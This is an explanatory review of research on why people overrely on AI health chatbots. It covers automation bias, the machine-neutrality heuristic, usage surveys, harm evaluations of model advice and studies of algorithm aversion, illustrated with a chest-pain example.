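# How perceived machine neutrality shapes overreliance on AI health guidance

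## Automation bias, trust and the use of AI for health advice

Overreliance on AI health guidance means accepting medical advice from an AI system when the advice is wrong. The system is usually a chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and roughly a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health. One of several explanations researchers have offered for overreliance is perceived neutrality, the belief that a source has no prejudice, emotion or interest that would slant its advice, whether or not this is true. A chatbot doesn't seem to earn a fee or lose patience, so people may question its answer less than they would a doctor's. Other researchers doubt this, and some argue that people rate advice lower once they learn that a machine wrote it.

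In an ordinary case, a 55-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since dinner and asks whether he should go to hospital. The chatbot replies that he probably has indigestion, and that he can take an antacid and see how he feels in the morning.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the source's advice, and researchers measure it by recording what people choose or do. The two often occur together, but someone who thinks little of chatbots may still follow one's advice to stay at home because the hospital is an hour's drive away.

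Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he can stay at home. If he is having a heart attack and stays, he has overrelied on the advice. If he has indigestion and drives to the hospital anyway, he has underrelied, because he rejected correct advice. Appropriate reliance would mean accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice in each case, which is hard because he has to choose before he can know which he has been given. He can discount the advice, giving it less weight because he doubts it or its source. For example, he might remember that chatbots make mistakes and call a nurse. Whether that is wise depends on how often the chatbot is right. Trust calibration describes how closely a person's trust in a system matches its reliability, so a person is badly calibrated if they trust a poor system greatly or a good one hardly at all.

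### Where the concepts come from

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. They defined disuse as neglecting or underusing automation, and traced it mostly to false alarms. When a dangerous condition is rare, most alarms will be false even if the system is good, and operators start to ignore them. Users could likewise start to ignore a chatbot that sent everyone with chest discomfort to hospital. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without much thought for how the people who work with the automation will perform.

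Psychologists then tried to produce misuse in the laboratory. Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automated aid failed to flag, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

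*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave instructions that contradicted the instruments on another six.

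Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid got 88.67 out of 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group, so they should not have ignored it. They also underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They therefore underrated the aid and overrelied on it in the same session, which is a problem for any theory that a flattering belief about machines leads directly to overreliance, including the neutrality theory.

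Part of the explanation may be that the students were busy, since the joystick task took up most of their attention. Skitka considered two explanations for the commission errors. People may follow the automated instruction without checking anything else, or they may look at the other information and give it less weight. A belief that machines are neutral would fit the second explanation fairly well, and it might contribute to the first if it makes checking seem unnecessary. Someone using a chatbot at home doesn't have to do a joystick task at the same time, so the students' error rates don't directly apply to them.

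Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, combined this work with research on trust between people. They give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

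In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still not use it, either because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth.

Perceived neutrality is a belief that can produce overreliance only if it first raises trust and the extra trust then changes what people do when the advice is wrong. An experiment that measures trust with a questionnaire but doesn't measure behavior therefore tests only part of the claim that perceived neutrality causes overreliance. The belief might come from the source label, which states who or what wrote the advice, or from the system's persona, the character it presents through its name, role, voice, warmth and manner. People might also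 already assume that whatever comes from a machine is objective, an assumption researchers call the machine heuristic.

Lee and See also recognized that calibration on average isn't enough. They use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in what the system can do. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function. Suppose a chatbot explains blood test results very well but is mediocre at judging whether chest pain can wait until morning. A user who trusts it equally for both might be well calibrated overall and still trust it too much about chest pain.

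### When the user has nothing to check against

The ship's officers and pilots in this literature had training, procedures and usually a second source of information. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were accurate. The man with the tight chest has none of these. He has no electrocardiogram, the heart tracing a hospital would take within minutes, and couldn't read one if he did. He has little to check the advice against except his pain, which may or may not get worse.

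This changes what a commission error is. The students passed over evidence they could see, but a layperson often has no access to the contrary evidence, so advice to check the answer is of little use unless it includes somewhere to check. Omissions are even harder to catch. If the reply doesn't mention that pain spreading to the arm or jaw is a reason to call an ambulance, a cardiologist would notice, but the man has no way of knowing that anything is missing.

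A man who asks an AI system about his chest has to supply the facts himself. If he leaves out that he gets breathless on the stairs, even a capable system can give him a bad answer. He also gets little practice at judging its advice. A pilot sees an autopilot behave well or badly over hundreds of flights, but the man may ask about his chest only once in his life. If he stays in bed and feels better by morning, he can't tell whether the advice was sound or he was lucky.

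Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand fully. Laypeople who get medical answers from an AI are a clear example. Because they can't judge the content, they have to rely on their impression of the source, so perceived neutrality can influence them more than it would a trained operator.

Some lay users are more vulnerable than others because they are less able to check the advice, have fewer alternatives to it, or would be harmed more by an error. The man's age means an error would harm him more, and if he had no doctor to ring, he would also have fewer alternatives.

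### How many people ask, and why

*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll of 1,343 American adults by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% had used chatbots for this purpose in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 34% ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a lower share, one in four, from a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults. Gallup surveyed people in the last months of 2025 and asked a different question, so the gap is little evidence of growth in use.

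People mostly use AI for health advice because they want a quick answer. This was a major reason for 65% of users in the KFF poll, and 71% of recent users in the West Health survey gave it as a reason. Many also use it to decide whether to see a doctor. In the KFF poll, 41% of users said that looking something up before deciding on a visit was a major reason. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of all adults used chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, or about 44% of those who use them for health.

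Cost and access push some people towards chatbots. In the KFF poll, 19% of users said a major reason was that they could not afford a health professional, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. Among users with incomes under $40,000, those shares rose to 32% and 25%. For users under 30, access was the bigger problem, cited by 38%. West Health reports a steeper income gradient, with 32% of recent users earning less than $24,000 a year turning to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

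Wealthier people are still more likely to use chatbots for health. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults do, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, with a similar gap between college graduates and people who did not go beyond high school. The typical user has a doctor and wants something faster. Users with the fewest alternatives are a minority, so an average over all users will tend to obscure them.

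Among recent users in the West Health survey, 21% gave as a reason that a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past, and 18% that they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. These answers come closest to perceived neutrality, since someone who has felt dismissed may well want a source that seems unprejudiced. They may equally want a source that is available when clinics are closed, as 42% of recent users were looking for help outside business hours. Neither this survey nor Pew's list of eight reasons included freedom from bias as an option, so they don't show how many people choose a chatbot because they think it is neutral.

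In the West Health survey, 33% of recent users trusted the health information they got from AI, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, yet 14% said that what the AI told them had led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. West Health estimates that this represents about 14 million adults, which looks too high, because 14% of its own estimate of 66 million users is about 9 million. In the KFF poll, 42% of those who had asked AI about physical health and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a professional.

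Skipping a visit on a chatbot's advice is overreliance only if the advice was wrong. Some of those people had a cold, and the chatbot was right to tell them so. The surveys recorded what people did but not whether the advice was correct, so they can't measure overreliance. The 11% of recent users who reported advice they believed was unsafe can't measure it either, because that figure leaves out unsafe advice that users didn't notice.

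The surveys show that people can make considerable use of AI for health information while trusting it only modestly. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of chatbot health users consider the information at least somewhat helpful, and 47% call it extremely or very helpful. People can find an answer useful without being sure that it is accurate. They also share medical information despite privacy concerns. In the KFF poll, 65% of the people who had shared personal medical information with an AI tool were worried about the privacy of such information.

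### How good the advice is now

How much people should discount AI health advice depends on its quality, and the best systems now do better than doctors on hard diagnostic problems. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study in the journal *Science*, in which the company's system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

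That system differs considerably from an ordinary chatbot. Its "orchestrator" runs a simulated panel of clinical experts who work on the case together, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). It could also order tests, which a man consulting a chatbot at home cannot do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients; the company plans a hospital study.

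Advice on what a patient should do next can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of such advice in *First, do NOHARM*. They started from written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist about a patient, and reworked 100 of them so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists and other physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, from clearly needed to clearly harmful. Three physicians rated each action, and an error counted as severe only if all three had put it in the most serious category.

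The latest tests, from mid-2026, covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, which search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the answer never mentioned. Some of these are probably grading artefacts, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer had only implied it. Still, omissions are the errors laypeople are least able to catch. Wu and colleagues worry about omissions even when the readers are doctors, because an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

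They also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model they evaluated. For someone who can't get an appointment, doing nothing may be the fairer comparison.

Neither study measures what a member of the public gets from an ordinary chat. In the NOHARM cases, doctors wrote the questions and the answers were meant for doctors. Every model did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that should have made no difference, and a frightened person's account of their symptoms will surely contain more such details than a physician's note. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of harm, cites an earlier evaluation closer to everyday use, in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions unsafe. It also notes that the standard benchmarks contain too few questions of the kind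 patients ask. The 5% to 13% figure describes only the text of the answers, not what people did with them.

Discounting AI advice too much can also do harm. Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians some of the NOHARM cases, with and without AI help. The physicians wrote better plans with AI, but they often left out good recommendations it had shown them. Plans that included all of those recommendations would have outscored both the physicians and the AI as they had used it. If trained doctors rely too little on a strong system, some patients presumably do too.

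How much the man with the tight chest should discount the advice to stay at home depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless trip to hospital does one unit of harm and sitting out a heart attack at home does 200. If *p* is the probability that "stay at home" is wrong, going to hospital is the better choice when 200*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The lowest rate of potentially severe harm in NOHARM was 2.9%. That rate covers all kinds of cases and isn't the same thing as *p*, but it gives little reason to think that a chatbot's reassurance about chest pain is wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

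If the chatbot had advised him to go, then by the same numbers he should follow that advice, even if it proves needless nine times out of ten. How much he should discount the advice therefore depends on what it recommends, and a general resolve to trust AI less could harm him if it led him to dismiss a warning. If he asks what a cholesterol figure means, a mistake would do little harm and could easily be corrected at the next appointment, so he could reasonably accept the answer more or less as given.

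## The view that people defer to AI because it seems neutral

People who can't judge a medical answer by its content have to judge it by its source. S. Shyam Sundar, a media psychologist at Penn State, has studied how they do this for decades, and he and his colleagues developed much of the theory behind the claim that people defer to AI because it seems neutral. In their account, many people hold a rule of thumb that machines are objective. When they see a sign that they are dealing with a machine, the rule comes to mind, and they accept content they might have questioned from a person.

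### How a cue triggers a mental shortcut

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) is about young people and websites, and was written well before today's chatbots. It addresses the problem that online information often has no clear source. For example, a friend might email you a story he found in a newsgroup, where somebody had copied it from a newspaper's site, which had taken it from a wire service. Few readers will weigh the credibility of everyone involved, so they look for a cue.

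A cue is anything that triggers a heuristic, a simple rule for judging such as "experts' statements can be trusted". In Sundar's example, a teenager reads advice about safe sex on a website and sees that the American Medical Association endorses it. The association's name is the cue that brings the rule about experts to mind, and the teenager accepts the advice without examining it much.

A person uses a heuristic only when three conditions hold: they have the cue in mind when they judge the content, the rule comes to mind easily, and the rule is relevant to the matter. A chatbot meets the first condition almost automatically, since its users generally know they are typing to a program. Whether the third holds depends on the question. The rule that machines are objective is clearly relevant to reading a blood test, but less clearly so to telling grief from depression.

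People can use heuristics as part of careful thought, but Sundar argues that they more often use them without noticing, and can say only that a message felt credible when asked why they believed it. If Sundar is right, surveys in which people say they use chatbots for speed or cost are weak evidence against the neutrality theory. This also makes the theory harder to refute, because a user's sincere denial that perceived neutrality influenced them would be weak evidence too.

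MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital media that can carry cues. Agency concerns who or what people take the source to be. In an earlier experiment, Sundar and Nass showed participants identical online news stories and varied who had supposedly selected them. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. Sundar attributes this to the machine heuristic, in this case the assumption that a computer has no ideological bias.

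Another result from the experiment fits this view less well. Participants most liked the stories they thought other users had chosen, and other users are neither machines nor especially objective. Sundar explains this with a different rule, the bandwagon heuristic, by which people like what others like. His model contains many such rules, and some have opposite effects. For example, a new website feature might raise credibility by seeming cool or lower it by seeming like empty show. With enough rules to choose from, a theorist can explain almost any result after the fact. A fairer test is to measure how strongly each person believes in the machine heuristic and then see whether a machine cue mainly affects the people who believe in it.

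### Giving a credit card number to a machine

In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) asked 160 people to find and buy a plane ticket online with the help of a chat agent, which was either a human or a machine. After returning the flight details, the agent asked for a credit card number. Participants reported how willing they were to give it and rated their agreement with five statements about machines.

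On average, people were more willing to give their card number to a machine than to a human. Strong believers in the machine heuristic were more willing than weak believers to give it to a machine, but no more willing to give it to a human. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that believers were just more trusting in general. Among people who didn't hold the belief, willingness was the same whether the agent was a human or a machine.

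Sundar and Kim suggest that people trust machines with private information because they believe machines don't gossip or intend to use it unlawfully. In Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, Sundar warns that the people who build and run the machines may well have such intentions, and that criminals could exploit this belief. The same caution applies to health advice. A chatbot has no financial interest of its own, but the company behind it may earn money from advertisers or from keeping people in conversation, and a user who thinks only about the program could miss this.

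The experiment wasn't about medicine, and it recorded only what participants said they intended to do. The belief it tested was mostly that machines are secure, and giving a card number to a machine isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the experiment shows how a belief about machines in general can change what people are willing to do with a particular one.

### From a machine cue to a wrong decision

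Applied to health advice, the theory describes a chain of four steps. For the man whose chest has felt tight since dinner, they would run as follows:

1. He notices that he is talking to a machine, perhaps because of a label or because the reply is instant.
2. He infers that it has no feelings about him, nothing to gain and no prejudice.
3. He looks less hard for reasons to doubt the answer.
4. He accepts the advice to take an antacid and stays at home, although he is having a heart attack.

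This is plausible because a layperson can question someone's motives without knowing any medicine. If a doctor at the end of a night shift told the man to go home, he might wonder whether she was tired of patients like him. If a private clinic urged him to come in for tests, he might wonder about the bill. These suspicions are crude and often unfair, but they sometimes lead people to ask a second question or call someone else. A chatbot gives him little to suspect, so the only check he can make without medical knowledge finds no problem.

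His mistake would be to treat an answer as correct because it has no motive behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors who tell people with chest pain to stay at home are wrong 2% of the time, and that a quarter of those errors happen because the doctor was tired or dismissive. The rest are honest mistakes. A chatbot that made the same honest mistakes and had no motives would be wrong 1.5% of the time. He would be right to trust it a little more than the doctors, but 1.5% is still three times the risk of about 0.5% at which, on the earlier figures, he ought to go to hospital. He could be right that the chatbot is neutral and still rely on it too much.

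Any of these steps can also fail. He might think of the chatbot as a sort of person, or infer that a machine can't understand his case. He might believe it is neutral and check anyway. Or he might accept its advice but still go to hospital because his wife insists.

### What people mean when they call a machine neutral

The term "neutrality" often covers several beliefs. People may think that a machine has no self-interest, has no prejudice, treats like cases alike, or is precise. Only the first two beliefs concern neutrality in the strict sense. Consistency and precision have more to do with competence, and someone could believe a machine has both while suspecting that its owner had slanted it.

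A belief that the source has no self-interest should matter most when following the advice costs money. A patient who wonders whether a surgeon is recommending a knee operation partly for the income may welcome a chatbot's opinion. The belief should matter less when someone asks what a cholesterol figure means, because hardly anyone suspects a doctor of misrepresenting a cholesterol result for gain.

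Freedom from prejudice matters most to people who think a clinician has judged them by their weight, sex or race, and for complaints such as pain, where the clinician has to decide whether to believe the patient. The West Health respondents who had felt dismissed by a provider would therefore be the group to study. Separate experiments test whether patients see AI as less biased than clinicians. A system can also give biased results without any prejudice against anyone. Sundar gives the example of a medical AI whose data come mostly from white, Western patients, so its results might not apply to other people.

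Consistency is reassuring, even though a system can make the same mistake every time. Chatbots are also less consistent than people may assume, as the NOHARM test showed when irrelevant details affected their answers. Precision is useful for a drug dose but can mislead someone asking about chest pain, because an exact probability of indigestion may sound as if it came from a measurement.

The man could mistakenly decide to stay at home because of what he believes about the chatbot's motives or about its competence, and the remedy would differ. If he trusts it because he thinks it has nothing to gain, telling him who pays for it might help. If he thinks computers don't make mistakes, he needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong.

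### Measuring the belief

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a questionnaire to measure which people hold the machine heuristic, using three surveys with 1,129 participants in all. They drew up possible items from their definition of the concept and from 270 people's answers to open-ended questions. They then gave the items to 448 other people and used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Finally, they used confirmatory factor analysis to check whether the same grouping held in a new sample of 411 people.

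They ended up with seven items that measure how strongly a person holds the heuristic, and six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

The seven items all reflect the same underlying belief, so a person who agrees with one should tend to agree with the others. Yang and Sundar treat the six groups of descriptions differently, as "formative indicators" that together make up the belief. Income, education and occupation contribute to social class in a similar way, though a poorly paid professor will score high on education and low on income. Likewise, someone can think of machines as highly efficient but not at all fair.

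Of the six groups, "fair" comes closest to perceived neutrality, while "expert" and "efficient" are about competence. Someone who thinks machines are impartial could therefore get the same score on the seven items as someone who thinks they are clever. A finding that people with high scores trust a machine more supports the machine heuristic as a whole, but it doesn't show that neutrality is responsible. This is probably the most serious weakness in using the scale to defend the neutrality theory.

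The list also includes "rigid", and rigidity can be the same quality as fairness. A machine that applies a rule to everyone won't favour one patient over another, but it also won't make an exception for an unusual case. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes a positive form of the heuristic, in which people assume that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative form, in which they assume that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments.

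Molina and Sundar studied content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a website should remove, and asked what predicts whether a user will view machines positively or negatively. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI, political ideology and "power usage" (roughly, how skilled and keen someone is with technology) also helped predict users' views.

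The link with distrust makes sense if the heuristic involves comparing machines with people. Someone who expects people to be careless or partisan can prefer a machine without thinking highly of it. This might partly explain why people in the health surveys acted on chatbot advice that they trusted only modestly. A woman whose last two doctors dismissed her symptoms may rate a chatbot as mediocre and still prefer it to a third doctor. But Molina and Sundar measured distrust of people in general, and many people with a low opinion of others still like their own doctor.

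Which form people apply also depends on how the machine does its task. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 291 American adults to see either a human or an AI fact-checker. It judged news by checking the evidence, by looking for features typical of fake news, or by a method it didn't explain. Both forms of the heuristic predicted how much people trusted the fact-checker. People were more likely to apply the negative form when the system checked evidence, although they understood that method better than the search for features.

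If this carries over to medicine, people would probably defer to AI more on some questions than on others. They may defer more when the task is to find known patterns in a heart tracing. They may defer less when someone must decide whether a particular man's chest pain can wait, because that involves weighing his history and his own account of the pain, and people may feel that a machine lacks the judgment required. A careful version of the neutrality theory therefore doesn't imply that people will overrely on AI for every medical question.

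A recent experiment gives more reason for caution. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Some participants saw an accurate claim and others an inaccurate one. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and less biased, and the claim as more accurate. Yet across the whole sample, ratings did not differ between the human and AI sources. A difference appeared only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic, and only in an analysis that Jung and colleagues added afterwards.

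That late finding resembles Sundar and Kim's result. The main finding is harder for the theory to explain, because a belief about machines should not improve people's opinion of a human journalist. People who agree that machines are objective may also tend to give generous ratings. Jung and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI has become so ordinary that people notice the label without letting it change their judgment. If they are right, results from 2008 or even 2019 may overstate the current effect of machine cues.

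### When an AI disagrees with a doctor

The closest medical evidence for the theory comes from *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which Sundar also worked on. The researchers studied what happens to patients' trust when a doctor consults an AI for a second opinion. Hiring doctors to treat many participants in exactly the same way would have been impractical, so they had a chatbot play a human doctor called Dr. Alex.

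In the study, 135 adults in the United States each had an online session with Dr. Alex about daily stress. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment for changing habits of thought and behaviour, and then offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot. CareBot either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. Participants then answered questions about the advice and their trust in the doctor.

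When CareBot disagreed, people saw the medical question as more uncertain, which lowered their trust in Dr. Alex. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible but made the doctor seem lazier, perhaps because people wondered why a doctor who was right needed to ask. These effects depended on how human Dr. Alex seemed, and more than half of the participants found the chatbot human-like. In an earlier conference version, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that disagreement made Dr. Alex seem less professionally autonomous.

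Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* reports the result that matters most for the neutrality theory. As the theory predicts, the same objection from the same machine raised uncertainty especially strongly among people who already held the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate, objective and precise than humans.

Suppose a doctor tells the man with the tight chest to go to hospital, and he then reads a chatbot's reply that it sounds like indigestion. If he holds the machine heuristic, he may start to doubt the doctor's good advice and wait until morning. The reply could cause this harmful delay even if it didn't convince him that he had indigestion.

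Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people defer to AI because it seems neutral. Their participants became less certain about a doctor, but they didn't have to choose a treatment or live with the result. No second human doctor disagreed with Dr. Alex, so a colleague's objection might have unsettled people just as much as CareBot's. The effect also depended on a belief that machines are both accurate and objective, so people who held it may have listened to CareBot because they thought it was accurate.

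In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 participants looked at a doctor's online profile, which reported that the doctor's diagnoses agreed 90% of the time with either AI systems or human experts. Neither version had a significant effect on how credible people found the doctor or on whether they intended to visit. But among people with low or moderate belief in the positive machine heuristic, the AI version made the doctor seem less competent and less trustworthy, and reduced their intention to visit.

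The belief again affected how people responded to AI, but the result only partly supports the neutrality theory. Sceptics rated the doctor lower, but the study doesn't report that strong believers rated the doctor higher. The AI version also put off people with little belief in the *negative* heuristic, which is odd, since they don't think that machines lack judgment. One possible reason is that 90% agreement also means disagreement in one case out of ten, which may have alarmed some people.

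### What would show that neutrality is responsible

The neutrality theory and its rivals predict different results when people read the same health advice but half are told that an AI wrote it and half that a doctor did. If people defer to AI because it seems neutral, those who hold the machine heuristic should accept the advice more often when they think it came from AI, including when it is wrong. Researchers who think people are averse to algorithms expect the AI label to reduce acceptance. Those who think wording matters more than the source expect the label to make little difference.

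A second test would keep the AI label but give users a reason to doubt the chatbot's neutrality. Researchers could give all users the same information about its accuracy, but tell only some of them that a drug company pays for it. If people rely on the chatbot because it seems neutral, those told about the sponsor should rely on it less. If people rely on it because they think it is clever or because it writes well, the sponsor should matter much less. The test would also separate perceived neutrality from perceived competence, which the seven-item scale can't do.

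Sundar also expected a human-like interface to make a system seem less objective, which should weaken the machine heuristic, though it might make the system more credible on emotional matters. People might then trust a chatbot with a name and a sympathetic manner more on loneliness and less on blood tests.

None of the studies so far recorded whether people followed wrong health advice, which is the last step in the chain. Sundar and Kim asked about intentions, Liao and colleagues measured trust in a fact-checker, and Chen and colleagues measured trust in a doctor. Jung and colleagues included false claims but only asked people to rate them.

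Experiments outside medicine show that people defer to AI even when it is wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, and arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. With AI available, hardly anyone declined. People answered more questions but were right about a third as often as those without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

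When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. This fits the idea that reduced scrutiny is part of the problem, since people scrutinised more when accuracy was rewarded. But the study mainly compared having AI advice with having none, so a confident wrong answer from a human stranger might have influenced people just as much. To connect perceived neutrality with overreliance, an experiment would have to measure how neutral people believe AI is, then give them the same wrong medical advice from a machine or a doctor and record what they do.

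## The view that an AI label makes people trust health advice less

Researchers have often given people identical health advice and told only some of them that an AI wrote it. In most of these experiments, the AI label lowered people's ratings of the advice, which is the opposite of what the neutrality theory predicts. On this view, people follow a chatbot's wrong answer despite knowing that it came from a machine. Overreliance would then need another cause, perhaps how well chatbots write or how hard it is to see a doctor.

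### The same advice under three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, reported two experiments with a total of 2,280 people. Each participant read four short exchanges in which a member of the public asked a digital health platform about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. The researchers attributed the same answers to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or the two together. The joint label was the accurate one, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them.

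In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when it was labeled as coming from a doctor rather than an AI. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations for reliability and 0.27 for empathy. With a difference of that size, a random person who saw the doctor label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

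Participants rated advice labelled as coming from both a doctor and AI no better than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. The labels also made no difference to how easy participants found the advice to understand, so they didn't rate AI-labelled advice lower on every measure.

The second experiment repeated these results in a representative UK sample of 1,230 people, and also asked how willing they were to follow the advice. People were less willing when they thought AI was involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Willingness to follow advice is closer to reliance than a rating of empathy is, but it is still only what people said they would do.

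Long, Oyewole and colleagues found a similar penalty for prevention messages in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They showed 1,500 American adults real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. A badge stating that AI had generated or edited the posts lowered their credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Posts labeled as edited by AI were rated no more credible than those labeled as generated by it.

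People who saw the AI badge also learned slightly less. Long and colleagues put the loss at 17%, but that figure matches the drop in the *odds* of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79% of the questions right, so the badge lowered scores by roughly three percentage points. A similar badge saying that no AI was used did not lower scores, so the badge itself probably wasn't the distraction. People may read less carefully when they think a machine wrote the text, which could also make them less likely to notice mistakes.

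People can also trust doctors less for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if they learned that the doctor used AI, even for administrative work. They were less willing to book an appointment with that doctor.

### Why people might discount a machine's advice

One proposed reason is that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business school students had done, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another participant's. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies.

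People who had watched the model make forecasts, some of them inaccurate, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though 83% of those who watched both the model and the human saw the model do better. Seeing the human's errors, which were often larger, didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

This finding is narrower than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. Participants who hadn't seen the model err had more confidence in it than in the human, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept algorithms whose errors they don't see. People often don't see errors in health advice, since someone who feels better by morning may never learn that the advice was reckless. Reis and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the chatbot make mistakes either, so if past errors explain their low ratings, their distrust must predate the study.

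Another explanation is that patients worry a machine will ignore what is particular about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) called this worry "uniqueness neglect". It found that people were less likely to use health care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it.

Longoni and colleagues tested this explanation and found that people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. These results are consistent with the idea that people mainly feared a machine would treat them as an average patient.

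The last result seems to conflict with Reis and colleagues' finding that a doctor's involvement didn't remove the penalty. Who was in charge may explain the difference. In Longoni and colleagues' study, a human made the decision with AI's help, whereas in Reis and colleagues' second experiment, a chatbot wrote the answer and a doctor revised it. The literature review in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* also found conflicting experimental results on advice from a doctor and an AI together.

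*Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, a survey of two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic, did not support the uniqueness explanation. Only about one person in ten would have chosen an AI physician over a human one. Whether people felt that human physicians neglected their uniqueness helped explain who would, but whether they feared that AI would neglect it did not. This fits the West Health finding that some respondents turned to AI after a provider had dismissed them.

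### Fairness and carelessness

The uniqueness argument is close to the negative form of the machine heuristic. Equal treatment by an AI can seem fair to a woman whose doctor judged her by her weight, but careless to a man who thinks his case is unusual.

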